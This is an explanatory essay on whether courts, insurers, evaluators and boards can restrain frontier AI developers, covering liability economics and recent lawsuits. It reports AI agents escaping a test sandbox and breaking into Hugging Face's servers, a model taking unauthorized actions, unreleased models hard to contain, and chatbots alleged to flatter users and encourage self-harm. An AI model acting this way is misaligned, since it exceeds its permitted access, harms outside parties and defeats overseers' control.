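# Can insurers, courts and other institutional checks restrain AI developers?

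## What it takes to restrain an AI developer

Institutional checks are established bodies and processes outside a company's management that can change what the company does. Apart from a dedicated government regulator, the main checks on an AI company are courts, insurers, standards bodies, independent evaluators, and investors and boards of directors. Most of them developed in response to older dangers such as fire, road traffic and nuclear power. It is an open question how far they can restrain frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

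Developers already restrain themselves to some extent, but competition limits their willingness to do so. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends partly on its developers being "willing (or required)" to hold it back at signs of trouble. Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It therefore recommends some precautions to the whole industry that it will not promise to follow alone. Trout (2026) adds in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that a developer pays the full cost of its safety research, while its competitors share the benefit.

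The Washington think tank CSIS notes in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that the US government has preferred a "light-touch" approach to AI requirements. CSIS calls insurance the most important regulator, in practice, of how American businesses use AI, but that claim doesn't extend to how developers build it.

### The decisions that carry the danger

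A developer first decides whether to train a model and how large to make it. It then tests the model and uses it internally. It may release the model to customers and later withdraw it. Someone could slow or stop the process at any of these points.

Anthropic's announcements of 30 November 2026 show that training, release and internal use are separate decisions. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company put off training its next model. The delay affects pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data, and will last at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the TechCrunch story quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address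 security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse, and had limited employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

A developer can also stop partway through training. After its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that pause and similar ones at Anthropic.

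A developer can withdraw a model only while it keeps the model on computers it controls. Once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot recall the copies. Anthropic still controlled its models in June 2026, when the US government used export controls to restrict two of them.

Very few people make the decision at each point. Anthropic's chief executive and one designated officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the plans that follow from it. The board normally learns of their decisions afterwards. Its approval is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee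 oversees them.

### Models that never leave the building

Internal use means a company running its own model before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warned early that the most advanced systems would be used inside companies first, with little governance in place. Employees use these models for tasks that shape the next generation of models, including AI research, producing training data and evaluating other models (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, 2026).

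The same model can be more dangerous inside the company than outside it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that developers often run internal versions with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" versions trained to comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to change the company's code or start training runs, which a customer's chatbot cannot do. Kwon and Casper describe internal use as "upstream" of release, because how a company uses its best models now determines what it can sell later. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged that, for the main kinds of misalignment it considered (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), internal use was more likely than outside use to lead to catastrophic harm.

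The gap between internal and released models became a public issue on 24 November 2026, when Axios published Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen unnamed sources told Mills that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that these models had proved difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

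Anonymous testimony cannot settle how large the gap between unreleased and released models is, but other evidence confirms that it exists. An Anthropic mathematician had just used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. In August, Anthropic had disclosed an internal "Model 2" that was noticeably better at many tasks than Mythos 5, the company's strongest released model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that employees used it heavily for coding and data generation and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic then described the improvement as smaller than the previous jump between its models.

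Developers have begun to set conditions on internal use of their models. OpenAI introduced an alignment test that its Astra model had to pass before more employees could use it. The company sets that test and judges the result. An outside body that gets involved only when a product reaches the market would have no part in the decision.

### Five kinds of check

Courts can issue injunctions, which order a company to do something or to stop doing something. They can also order it to pay for harm it has caused, and the legal duty to pay is called liability. Under a negligence rule, a company is liable only if it took less than reasonable care, while under strict liability it must pay however careful it was.

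Insurers accept part of a possible loss in return for a payment, called the premium. They first assess the risk and decide whether to offer cover and on what terms, which is called underwriting. They may add exclusions, clauses that remove certain kinds of loss from the policy, and they buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, against very large losses. Cover also creates moral hazard, which means that people take less care when someone else bears the loss. Insurers try to reduce this by inspecting customers, charging careful ones less and making safety measures a condition of the policy.

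Standards bodies publish technical standards, which specify how to build, test or manage something. A standard has no legal force of its own, but a law, contract or insurance policy can require compliance with it. In the United States, for example, the National Fire Protection Association, which fire insurers founded in 1896, drafts model fire codes that state and local governments adopt.

Independent evaluators are outside organisations that test a developer's models or safety practices. Anthropic has given three of them, METR, SecureBio and Accenture, what it calls "employee-like access" to its models, as Johnson reported.

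Investors and lenders fund training and can withhold the money or attach conditions to it. A board of directors can overrule or replace the chief executive, but it works as an outside check only to the extent that its members do not answer to the managers they supervise.

### Raising the cost, informing, forbidding

These bodies act on a developer by raising the cost of a choice, revealing information, or forbidding the choice.

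Damages, higher premiums and more expensive loans all raise a developer's costs. The developer can still pay and carry on, so the effect depends on how much it stands to gain. Information works less directly, because somebody has to act on it. In an example from Charnock and colleagues, the developer itself could act. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. If Anthropic had not wanted to fix them, a customer, a court or an insurer would have had to put pressure on it. An injunction or a board's veto forbids a choice, so the size of the profit doesn't matter as long as the developer obeys.

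Losing insurance can amount to a prohibition, not just a higher cost, when other institutions require the insurance. In 2012 the United States and its European allies used sanctions to cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude oil. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance before a ship may dock, so shipowners stopped taking the cargo and Iran's exports fell steeply, as CSIS recounts.

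### Five tests of a check

Whether a check can restrain a frontier developer depends on five things.

1. Does it reach the dangerous decision? A rule that attaches to release leaves training and internal use alone. Kwon and Casper found this gap in a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which provides for enforcement only once a company releases a system.

2. Does it act before the harm? Courts usually award damages after somebody has suffered. The prospect of paying can make managers careful earlier, but only if they take the danger seriously and expect the company to be there when the bill arrives.

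3. Can it see what the developer knows? Users, researchers and journalists all produce evidence about a released model. About an internal one, outsiders learn what the company tells them. California requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in the law for verifying them independently. Even full access has a ceiling, since Anthropic admitted in August that its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in its models' abilities.

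4. Is its sanction large enough to matter? Trout describes a race for a market that could be worth anything from a hundred billion dollars to several trillion, and a penalty of a few million is small beside that. A penalty can also be too large to collect. A company that cannot pay the full damages a court could award is judgment-proof, and raising the award further gives it no more reason for care.

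5. Is it independent of the developer? An evaluator that needs the developer's next contract has a reason to be gentle. Anthropic's policy recognises the problem: its outside reviewers should not be teams whose revenue depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Independence can conflict with the need to see inside, because the evaluators with the best access often have it by the developer's permission.

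### The tests applied to car insurance

Massachusetts made liability insurance compulsory for drivers in 1927, and every other American state except New Hampshire eventually did the same. The dangerous decisions are whether to drive, which car to choose and how to behave on the road. Since the law forbids driving without insurance, insurers can stop someone from driving legally by refusing to cover them, and premiums can influence the choice of car. Insurers find it harder to influence how people drive, though they have tried safety courses and telematics, devices that record a person's driving.

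Car insurance does fairly well on timing and knowledge. The driver pays before any accident happens, and a bad record raises the next year's premium. The insurer knows about past claims, can measure driving directly if the customer accepts a device, and can compare the driver's record with those of many others. The sanction is also large enough, because a higher premium matters to most households and a driver who loses cover altogether has to stop driving or break the law. The driver doesn't control the insurer, and an insurer that is lenient to win customers pays more in claims later.

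A driver's insurance policy does not bind the manufacturer, who decides how safe the car is. Insurers influenced manufacturers in other ways. They paid for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, founded in 1959, whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades. They also lobbied for laws requiring airbags. Trout credits such work with contributing to a 90 percent fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. Its contribution is hard to determine because roads, traffic law and emergency medicine improved over the same period.

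AI developers are much harder for insurers to restrain than drivers are. Insurers can learn from millions of fairly similar drivers, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and their models change within months. A car crash usually causes visible damage and leads to a claim, while a failure inside a laboratory may leave no trace that an outsider could find. State law requires drivers to buy insurance, but Trout describes compulsory insurance for AI catastrophes as something a government could still try if gentler measures fail. Drivers also need liability insurance because courts can make them pay the people they injure, and insurers will have the same influence over AI developers only if courts can make developers pay for the harm they cause.

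## How the threat of damages should make developers careful

Tort law lets people claim compensation from those who injure them or damage their property. Economists measure how much reason this gives a company to be careful by comparing the cost of a precaution with the fall it brings in the company's expected payments:

expected payments = probability of harm × chance that a court holds the company liable × the smaller of the loss and the company's assets

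The last term has a ceiling because a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

Suppose that a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $200 billion loss, and that it could halve this chance by spending $400 million a year. Society's expected loss would fall from $2 billion to $1 billion a year, so the precaution is worth taking. Now suppose that the developer has assets of $50 billion and an even chance of escaping liability. Its expected payments would fall from $250 million to $125 million a year. The developer would save less than a third of what the precaution costs, so it would not spend the money. If its assets exceeded $200 billion and its chance of escaping liability were the same, it would save $500 million a year and take the precaution.

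The table also shows what the two companies would do if courts always held them liable.

| Company's assets | Chance of liability | Yearly saving from the precaution | Spends $400 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 50% | $125 million | No |
| $50 billion | 100% | $250 million | No |
| Over $200 billion | 50% | $500 million | Yes |
| Over $200 billion | 100% | $1 billion | Yes |

More reliable courts double the saving for both companies, but the poorer one still declines the precaution. At even odds, the precaution pays for itself only for a company with more than $160 billion to lose. Even the richer company is less careful than society would want. At even odds, it would refuse a precaution costing $600 million, although the benefit to society is still $1 billion.

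### When the bill is larger than the company

A company with $50 billion is judgment-proof against a $200 billion loss, meaning it can't pay the full damages. Harm beyond $50 billion costs it nothing more, so it would save nothing by taking a precaution that cut the possible loss from $200 billion to $100 billion without making it less likely.

Limited assets can also give a company a slight incentive to spend more on safety. If a disaster would bankrupt the company, some of the money it spends on safety would otherwise have gone to victims, which makes safety a little cheaper for the company. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that this effect matters less as disasters become rarer. In the example, it reduces the $400 million cost by only about $1 million.

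Small oil and gas producers in Texas provide some of the best evidence that companies respond to limits on what they can lose. A producer has to plug each well at the end of its life to stop it contaminating groundwater and leaking methane. If the producer goes bankrupt first, the state has to deal with the "orphan" well. A 2001 Texas law required all operators to post a bond, a financial guarantee against such costs. An operator could cover all its wells with one bond. The Texas House Research Organization lists the amount as $25,000 for ten wells or fewer, $50,000 for up to about a hundred and $250,000 for more. Insurers base the price of a bond on the operator's finances and safety record, as the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains.

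Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the rule's effects. Each company had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003, and the state regulator had assigned the renewal months. During that year, Boomhower could therefore compare companies that already had bonds with similar companies that were not yet due to renew.

Many small producers left the industry. The *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* follows companies that were already producing before 1997. About 15 percent of them left in the year the rule came in, compared with 9 percent the year before. Among the smallest fifth, the share leaving rose from about 17 percent to 28 percent, while among the largest fifth it was about 7 percent in both years. Output from the smaller four-fifths of companies fell by about 5 percent when they became bonded,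 and Boomhower found no such fall at licence renewals in other years.

The environmental record improved as well. Companies leaving the industry abandoned 65 percent fewer orphan wells per lease. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69 percent relative to the number of active drilling rigs, or 51 percent when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison. The figures for violations and blowouts are less certain than those for output because they compare the years before and after the law, and something else may have changed, though Boomhower found that the other Texas rules of the period were mostly procedural.

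Some of the improvement came from operators taking more care, and some came from the worst operators leaving, with most of their production passing to larger companies with better records. The bonds had these effects even though they were small. Plugging a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, so the $25,000 bond would barely pay to plug one well out of ten.

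The rule did not end the problem, partly because companies can pass their liabilities to poorer companies. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that owners often transfer low-revenue wells to companies with less revenue, and that the new owners are less likely to plug them. Cowan (2026) reports in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* that the bill for dealing with the state's orphan wells had reached a record $202 million by May 2026. An AI developer might similarly put its riskiest work into a separate company with few assets.

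### Are the largest developers rich enough to deter?

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, expected to find that developers take too little care mainly because they are judgment-proof, meaning that they could not pay all the damages they might owe. Trout concluded that this was not the main reason. The test was whether each company could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one firm. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could clearly pay, but smaller start-ups probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were hard to classify because their ability to pay depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. These figures date from mid-2025, and both companies have grown a great deal since.

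Trout also objects that the standard model counts only the assets a company has today and ignores the future profits it would lose in bankruptcy. Trout guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. Trout thinks the race for market share distorts their decisions at least as much as limited assets do.

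The $20 billion threshold suits a study of what insurance can do, but it is not an estimate of how much damage AI could cause. If the loss were $200 billion, as in the example above, the technology giants might still be able to pay, but a company worth a few tens of billions could not. A company with net assets of $400 billion could pay two-fifths of $1 trillion in damages, but only 8 percent of $5 trillion. Some of the technology giants have stock-market values above $1 trillion, but a disaster on that scale would probably destroy much of that value just when victims needed it. Trout's conclusion therefore holds for losses in the tens of billions, but every developer is judgment-proof for losses in the trillions, where deterrence matters most.

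### What victims have to prove

Whether a court holds a developer liable depends partly on the legal rule. In the United States, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers, according to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), an earlier guide for developers and policymakers by Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, covers both large-scale harm that models cause on their own and harm that people use them to cause. Under the basic duty, as Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung summarised it in Lawfare (2024), a developer must take reasonable care not to injure anyone it foreseeably puts at risk, whether or not that person is a customer. The duty covers developing and storing models as well as releasing them, so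 it extends to internal use.

To win a negligence case, a victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which lawyers call breach, and that this failure caused the harm. Both can be difficult to prove when the case involves AI.

Whether a developer breached its duty of care depends on what it did internally, such as which tests it ran and which warnings it ignored. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that developers disclose too little about their testing and safety procedures for outsiders to establish liability properly. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, but that takes time and money. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from a model's behaviour alone when the model has plainly malfunctioned, for example by urging a user to commit suicide. A stronger version of this rule would require the developer to prove it had been careful.

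Causation can be even harder to prove. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who uses an AI model to find a software flaw and write the code to exploit it. The victim may never learn that AI was involved. Even if the victim finds out, the developer can argue that the attacker could have used a different model or managed without one.

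Strict liability removes the need to prove breach, though not causation. American courts already apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting, and Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that they should treat frontier AI development the same way. If strict liability raised the chance of liability in the example from 50 to 90 percent, the richer company's saving would rise from $500 million to $900 million. The poorer company would save $225 million and would still decline the precaution.

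Strict liability also makes a company account for the risk that remains after it takes precautions. In the example, the precaution leaves a 0.5 percent chance of a $200 billion loss each year, or an expected annual loss of $1 billion. Under negligence, a careful company pays for none of this, so it has no financial reason to ask whether it should run the project at all. Under strict liability, a company that could pay would have to count that loss when deciding whether to train or release the model. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, compare this to a carbon price, which makes companies pay for the damage their emissions do.

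Ramakrishnan objects that developers don't receive all the benefits of their models, so making them pay all the costs would lead them to hold back useful ones. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that one beginner learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft, and the developer might respond by making the model a worse tutor for everyone. Weil would subsidize the benefits that developers aren't paid for. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would leave the developer with the same reason to block a particular answer, and that no government is likely to run a scheme precise enough to change that.

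A narrower rule could apply strict liability only to especially dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. That would protect the programming tutor, but courts would have to decide which abilities qualify. Finding flaws in complex software, for example, helps the people defending it as well as those attacking it.

### Why negligence may work better near bankruptcy

Ramakrishnan's other main objection comes from the judgment-proof problem. A developer with less than $1 trillion might have two ways to release a model. One carries a 1 percent chance of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1 percent chance of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, a jury might find that the company had taken reasonable care by choosing the safer release,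 in which case it would owe nothing and survive.

The earlier example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose courts always reach the right answer and regard the $400 million precaution as reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company with $50 billion declines the precaution because it would save only $250 million in expected damages. The company would still have to pay if the remaining 0.5 percent risk came true. Under negligence, the precaution frees the company from liability altogether and saves it $500 million, so it accepts.

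For losses that no developer could pay in full, negligence gives developers more reason to take care than strict liability does, even though strict liability looks tougher. This advantage depends on courts being good at recognising care. If a careless company has an even chance of escaping liability, the saving from taking care under negligence falls to $250 million, and the company again declines to take the precaution. Courts would also have to judge precautions against dangers that nobody has seen before, using standards that the industry is still working out.

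Negligence liability can also give companies a reason not to look for dangers. A test that reveals a danger may help a company fix it, but the result is also evidence that the company knew. Ramakrishnan expects the fear of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and regards this as especially serious because society relies on them to find those risks. Schwarcz and Wolff saw a related problem in cybersecurity, where insurers brought in lawyers early to keep information about incidents out of later lawsuits. They fear that more liability for AI companies could likewise produce symbolic safeguards and better legal defences without making the systems safer. For these reasons, although Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability, he or she concludes that governments urgently need to regulate before any harm occurs.

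### A disaster that leaves no courts

Damages depend on a victim who can sue and a court that can make the company pay. A disaster that killed most people or destroyed the government would leave no such victim or court. The chance of liability in the formula would then be zero, so the expected payment would also be zero, however large the loss and however rich the company. Higher damages and stricter rules would not increase that payment.

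Managers would have other reasons to avoid such a disaster, since they would suffer along with everyone else. But they would bear only a tiny part of a loss that falls on billions of people, and liability is meant to make them consider the rest.

A partial collapse could also weaken deterrence. In an emergency, a government might suspend claims or rescue a developer it considered indispensable, and a company that expects to be rescued has less to fear from damages.

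Liability can still reduce the most extreme risks indirectly. Trout argues that precautions against catastrophes that humanity would survive should also help prevent human extinction, to the extent that the two risks are connected. For example, closer monitoring of internal models might catch one that was stealing data or one that was attempting something far worse. But liability gives a company no reason to pay for a precaution that helps only against extinction.

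### Collecting for the catastrophe early

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil believes that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. Weil therefore proposes making developers pay for that risk in smaller cases that reveal it, through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation.

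Some invented figures show how this could work. Suppose releasing a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $20 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $20 million. Suppose the release also carries a 1 percent chance of a smaller accident with the same cause, in which the model evades its monitors and does $50 million of damage. If a court would add $2 billion in punitive damages for the smaller accident, the developer faces an expected punitive payment of 1 percent of $2 billion, or $20 million, when it decides whether to release the model. That equals the expected loss from the catastrophe, so the developer has to take that loss into account even though no court could make it pay for the catastrophe itself.

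The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes how Weil combines punitive damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance. The required coverage increases with a model's dangerous abilities. The insurance matters because a large punitive award could bankrupt a developer.

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's own summary of the proposal, acknowledges an obstacle to it, which is that current law greatly limits punitive damages. The US Supreme Court has held that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and the award in the example is forty times. Weil replies that most critics doubt either the catastrophic risk or that the proposal is politically feasible, and that few dispute its merits if the risk is real.

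Courts would also have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. Weil and Arnold themselves reject a tax on AI risk because nobody can measure the risk in advance. They argue that courts would decide later, with more facts. A court could learn something from an accident about how a model fails, but much less about whether the chance of a far larger disaster was one in a million or one in a thousand. In the example, that difference would change the proper award from $2 billion to $2 trillion.

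A subtler worry is that developers would prevent the revealing accidents without making catastrophe less likely. They might train a model to avoid embarrassing small failures without changing its underlying aims. To address this, Weil would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. This condition is sensible, but it requires judges and juries to decide a technical question on which AI researchers may disagree.

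Economic theory supports part of Weil's case. Chen and colleagues modelled liability for AI-powered products and found that making companies pay damages that exceed the harm in ordinary cases can benefit society, even if it reduces their research. But when companies can direct research specifically at extreme risks, liability cannot produce the ideal result, and regulation that limits those risks may do better.

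The proposal also works only if a smaller accident is reasonably likely to happen before a larger one. If the chance of a smaller accident in the example were one in 100,000 instead of one in a hundred, the punitive award would have to be $2 trillion, and the developer would again be judgment-proof.

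## What lawsuits against AI developers have achieved so far

A lawsuit can change what a developer does long before a court decides who is right. The plaintiff begins by filing a complaint that sets out the harm, the legal basis for the claim and the remedy sought. Complaints are usually public, so customers, journalists and politicians can react immediately. The developer often responds with a motion to dismiss, which argues that the plaintiff has no legal claim even if the alleged facts are true. If the judge disagrees, each side can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath, a process American lawyers call discovery. Most cases then end in a settlement, and a few reach a verdict. A court can issue an injunction at the end of a case, or near the start if waiting would cause harm that money can't repair.

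By late 2026 plaintiffs had sued AI developers over deaths, pirated books, children's safety and a cyberattack. Several companies changed their chatbots after such suits. Some plaintiffs had asked judges to restrict the training of new models, but the judges had not ruled on those requests by mid-November.

### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, a companion chatbot service. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. She argued that the chatbot was a defective product and that the company had failed to warn of its dangers. She asked for damages and changes to the service.

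The company moved to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept this argument at that early stage and let most of the claims proceed. She also let Garcia treat the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. This helped Garcia because a product liability claim can be based on a defective design, without proof that anyone was careless.

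Character.AI announced new protections for minors on the day Garcia sued. In November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, which removed the feature at the centre of the case. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the design was defective, so later plaintiffs can cite Conway's early ruling but not a verdict.

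The lawsuit was probably not the only reason for the November change. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer law, had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September, and senators had proposed banning them for minors the day before Character.AI announced its decision.

The best-known case of this kind against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued in August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son and that OpenAI had rushed the safety testing of the model involved, GPT-4o. They asked for damages and an injunction requiring age checks, parental controls and regular audits by an independent monitor. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Raine had misused ChatGPT.

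A week after the parents filed their suit, OpenAI announced parental controls, which it introduced before the end of September. The suit also brought public attention to what had happened. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the suit and was "encouraged" by the company's response, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). OpenAI had a particular reason to listen to Bonta, who was then reviewing its plan to change its corporate structure.

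Dozens more private suits followed, some over violence against other people. A widow whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it, and OpenAI has answered with a free-speech defence, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. British Columbia has sued over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, alleging that OpenAI could have prevented it by warning the police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT. If appeals courts accepted the free-speech defence, many of these cases would end before discovery gave the plaintiffs access to the companies' internal records.

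### State attorneys general join in

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs alleges that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT and released it carelessly, and that the chatbot aided mass shooters, encouraged suicides and made minors dependent on it. The state relies on its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices.

Florida and OpenAI spent the summer disputing which court should hear the case. By July it was in federal court, and Florida was trying to return it to state court (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). A federal judge sent it back in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later, Florida asked for a temporary injunction.

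Eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they all allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to agree with users and imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They also allege that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged users to hurt themselves or others. The states want court orders changing how ChatGPT works, as well as civil penalties and damages.

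OpenAI replied that it already had parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). That was two months after Florida sued and two months before the other eight states did. Florida's suit, the private cases and the prospect of more lawsuits may have prompted the release, but the October suits can't have.

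An attorney general who sues under consumer-protection law avoids much of the difficulty of proving causation. A family suing over a death has to show that a chatbot's words helped cause it, while a state can win by showing that a company misled its customers about safety, whether or not anyone died. But if courts punish developers mainly for breaking safety promises, some may promise less and leave their models unchanged.

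Before states sued OpenAI, they brought a larger case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In 2023, 42 attorneys general sued the company over its products' effects on young people, and in August 2026 it agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, treats that settlement as background to the OpenAI suits. Newsroom America reports that the states' consumer-protection approach won only $942 million from Meta, so the two figures probably cover different things. Even $18 billion is only about a month of Meta's revenue, which was roughly $200 billion in 2025.

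The states had some advantages against Meta that they lack against OpenAI. Many more states took part, and Instagram changed slowly enough for evidence about it to stay relevant. OpenAI, by contrast, went from GPT-4 to testing GPT-5.6 and its successor in the three years that the Meta dispute lasted.

### The $1.5 billion copyright settlement

The largest known payment by a frontier developer in one of these cases came in a copyright suit unrelated to safety. In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books to build a library for training its models. Three authors sued in August 2024 on behalf of themselves and other writers, asking for damages and an injunction.

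In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was lawful "fair use", and so was scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought, but keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. The next month, he let the authors sue on behalf of everyone whose books were in the pirated collections and met certain conditions.

That second decision exposed Anthropic to potentially huge damages. American copyright law lets owners of registered works claim between $750 and $150,000 per work without proving that they lost money, and the amount depends on how deliberate the infringement was. For the roughly 480,000 books that the settlement eventually covered, a jury could have awarded between $360 million and $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and to destroy the pirated files. Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval on 25 September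 2025.

The settlement did not require Anthropic to withdraw or retrain any model, and the company released Claude Sonnet 4.5 four days after the judge approved the deal. Anthropic had already begun buying and scanning printed books in 2024, before the authors sued. The settlement cost less than 1 percent of the company's $183 billion valuation in a funding round that had just raised $13 billion.

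The case still shows when damages can frighten a developer. The authors could count the copies, the law set damages for each one, and a single lawsuit could combine hundreds of thousands of small claims. None of these conditions holds for an unsafe training run. For example, no statute sets damages for exposing the public to a risk.

### The attack on Hugging Face

City & State Pennsylvania (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The tests were meant to run in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet. The agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped the sandbox, broke into Hugging Face's servers and gained access to five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

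OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. In August, 15 states called on the company to be more open about what had happened. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and the evaluator METR published another. OpenAI acknowledged that its models had got around the controls on internet access and had also compromised some of its own research systems. It said it was isolating its tests more strictly, limiting internet access and adding monitoring.

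Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September over its agents' breach of Hugging Face. Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, did not sue. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) sets out LASST's allegation that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly entering a computer system without permission. LASST seeks injunctions and its legal fees, but no damages. One injunction would forbid OpenAI from knowingly gaining unauthorised access to anyone's computers, directly or through its agents.

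LASST points to a California law, in force since January 2026, that stops the developer or user of an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That would rule out the defence that OpenAI's agents did the hacking without being told to. The law leaves other defences open, so OpenAI can still dispute what it knew and what it could have foreseen. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the suit "completely without merit".

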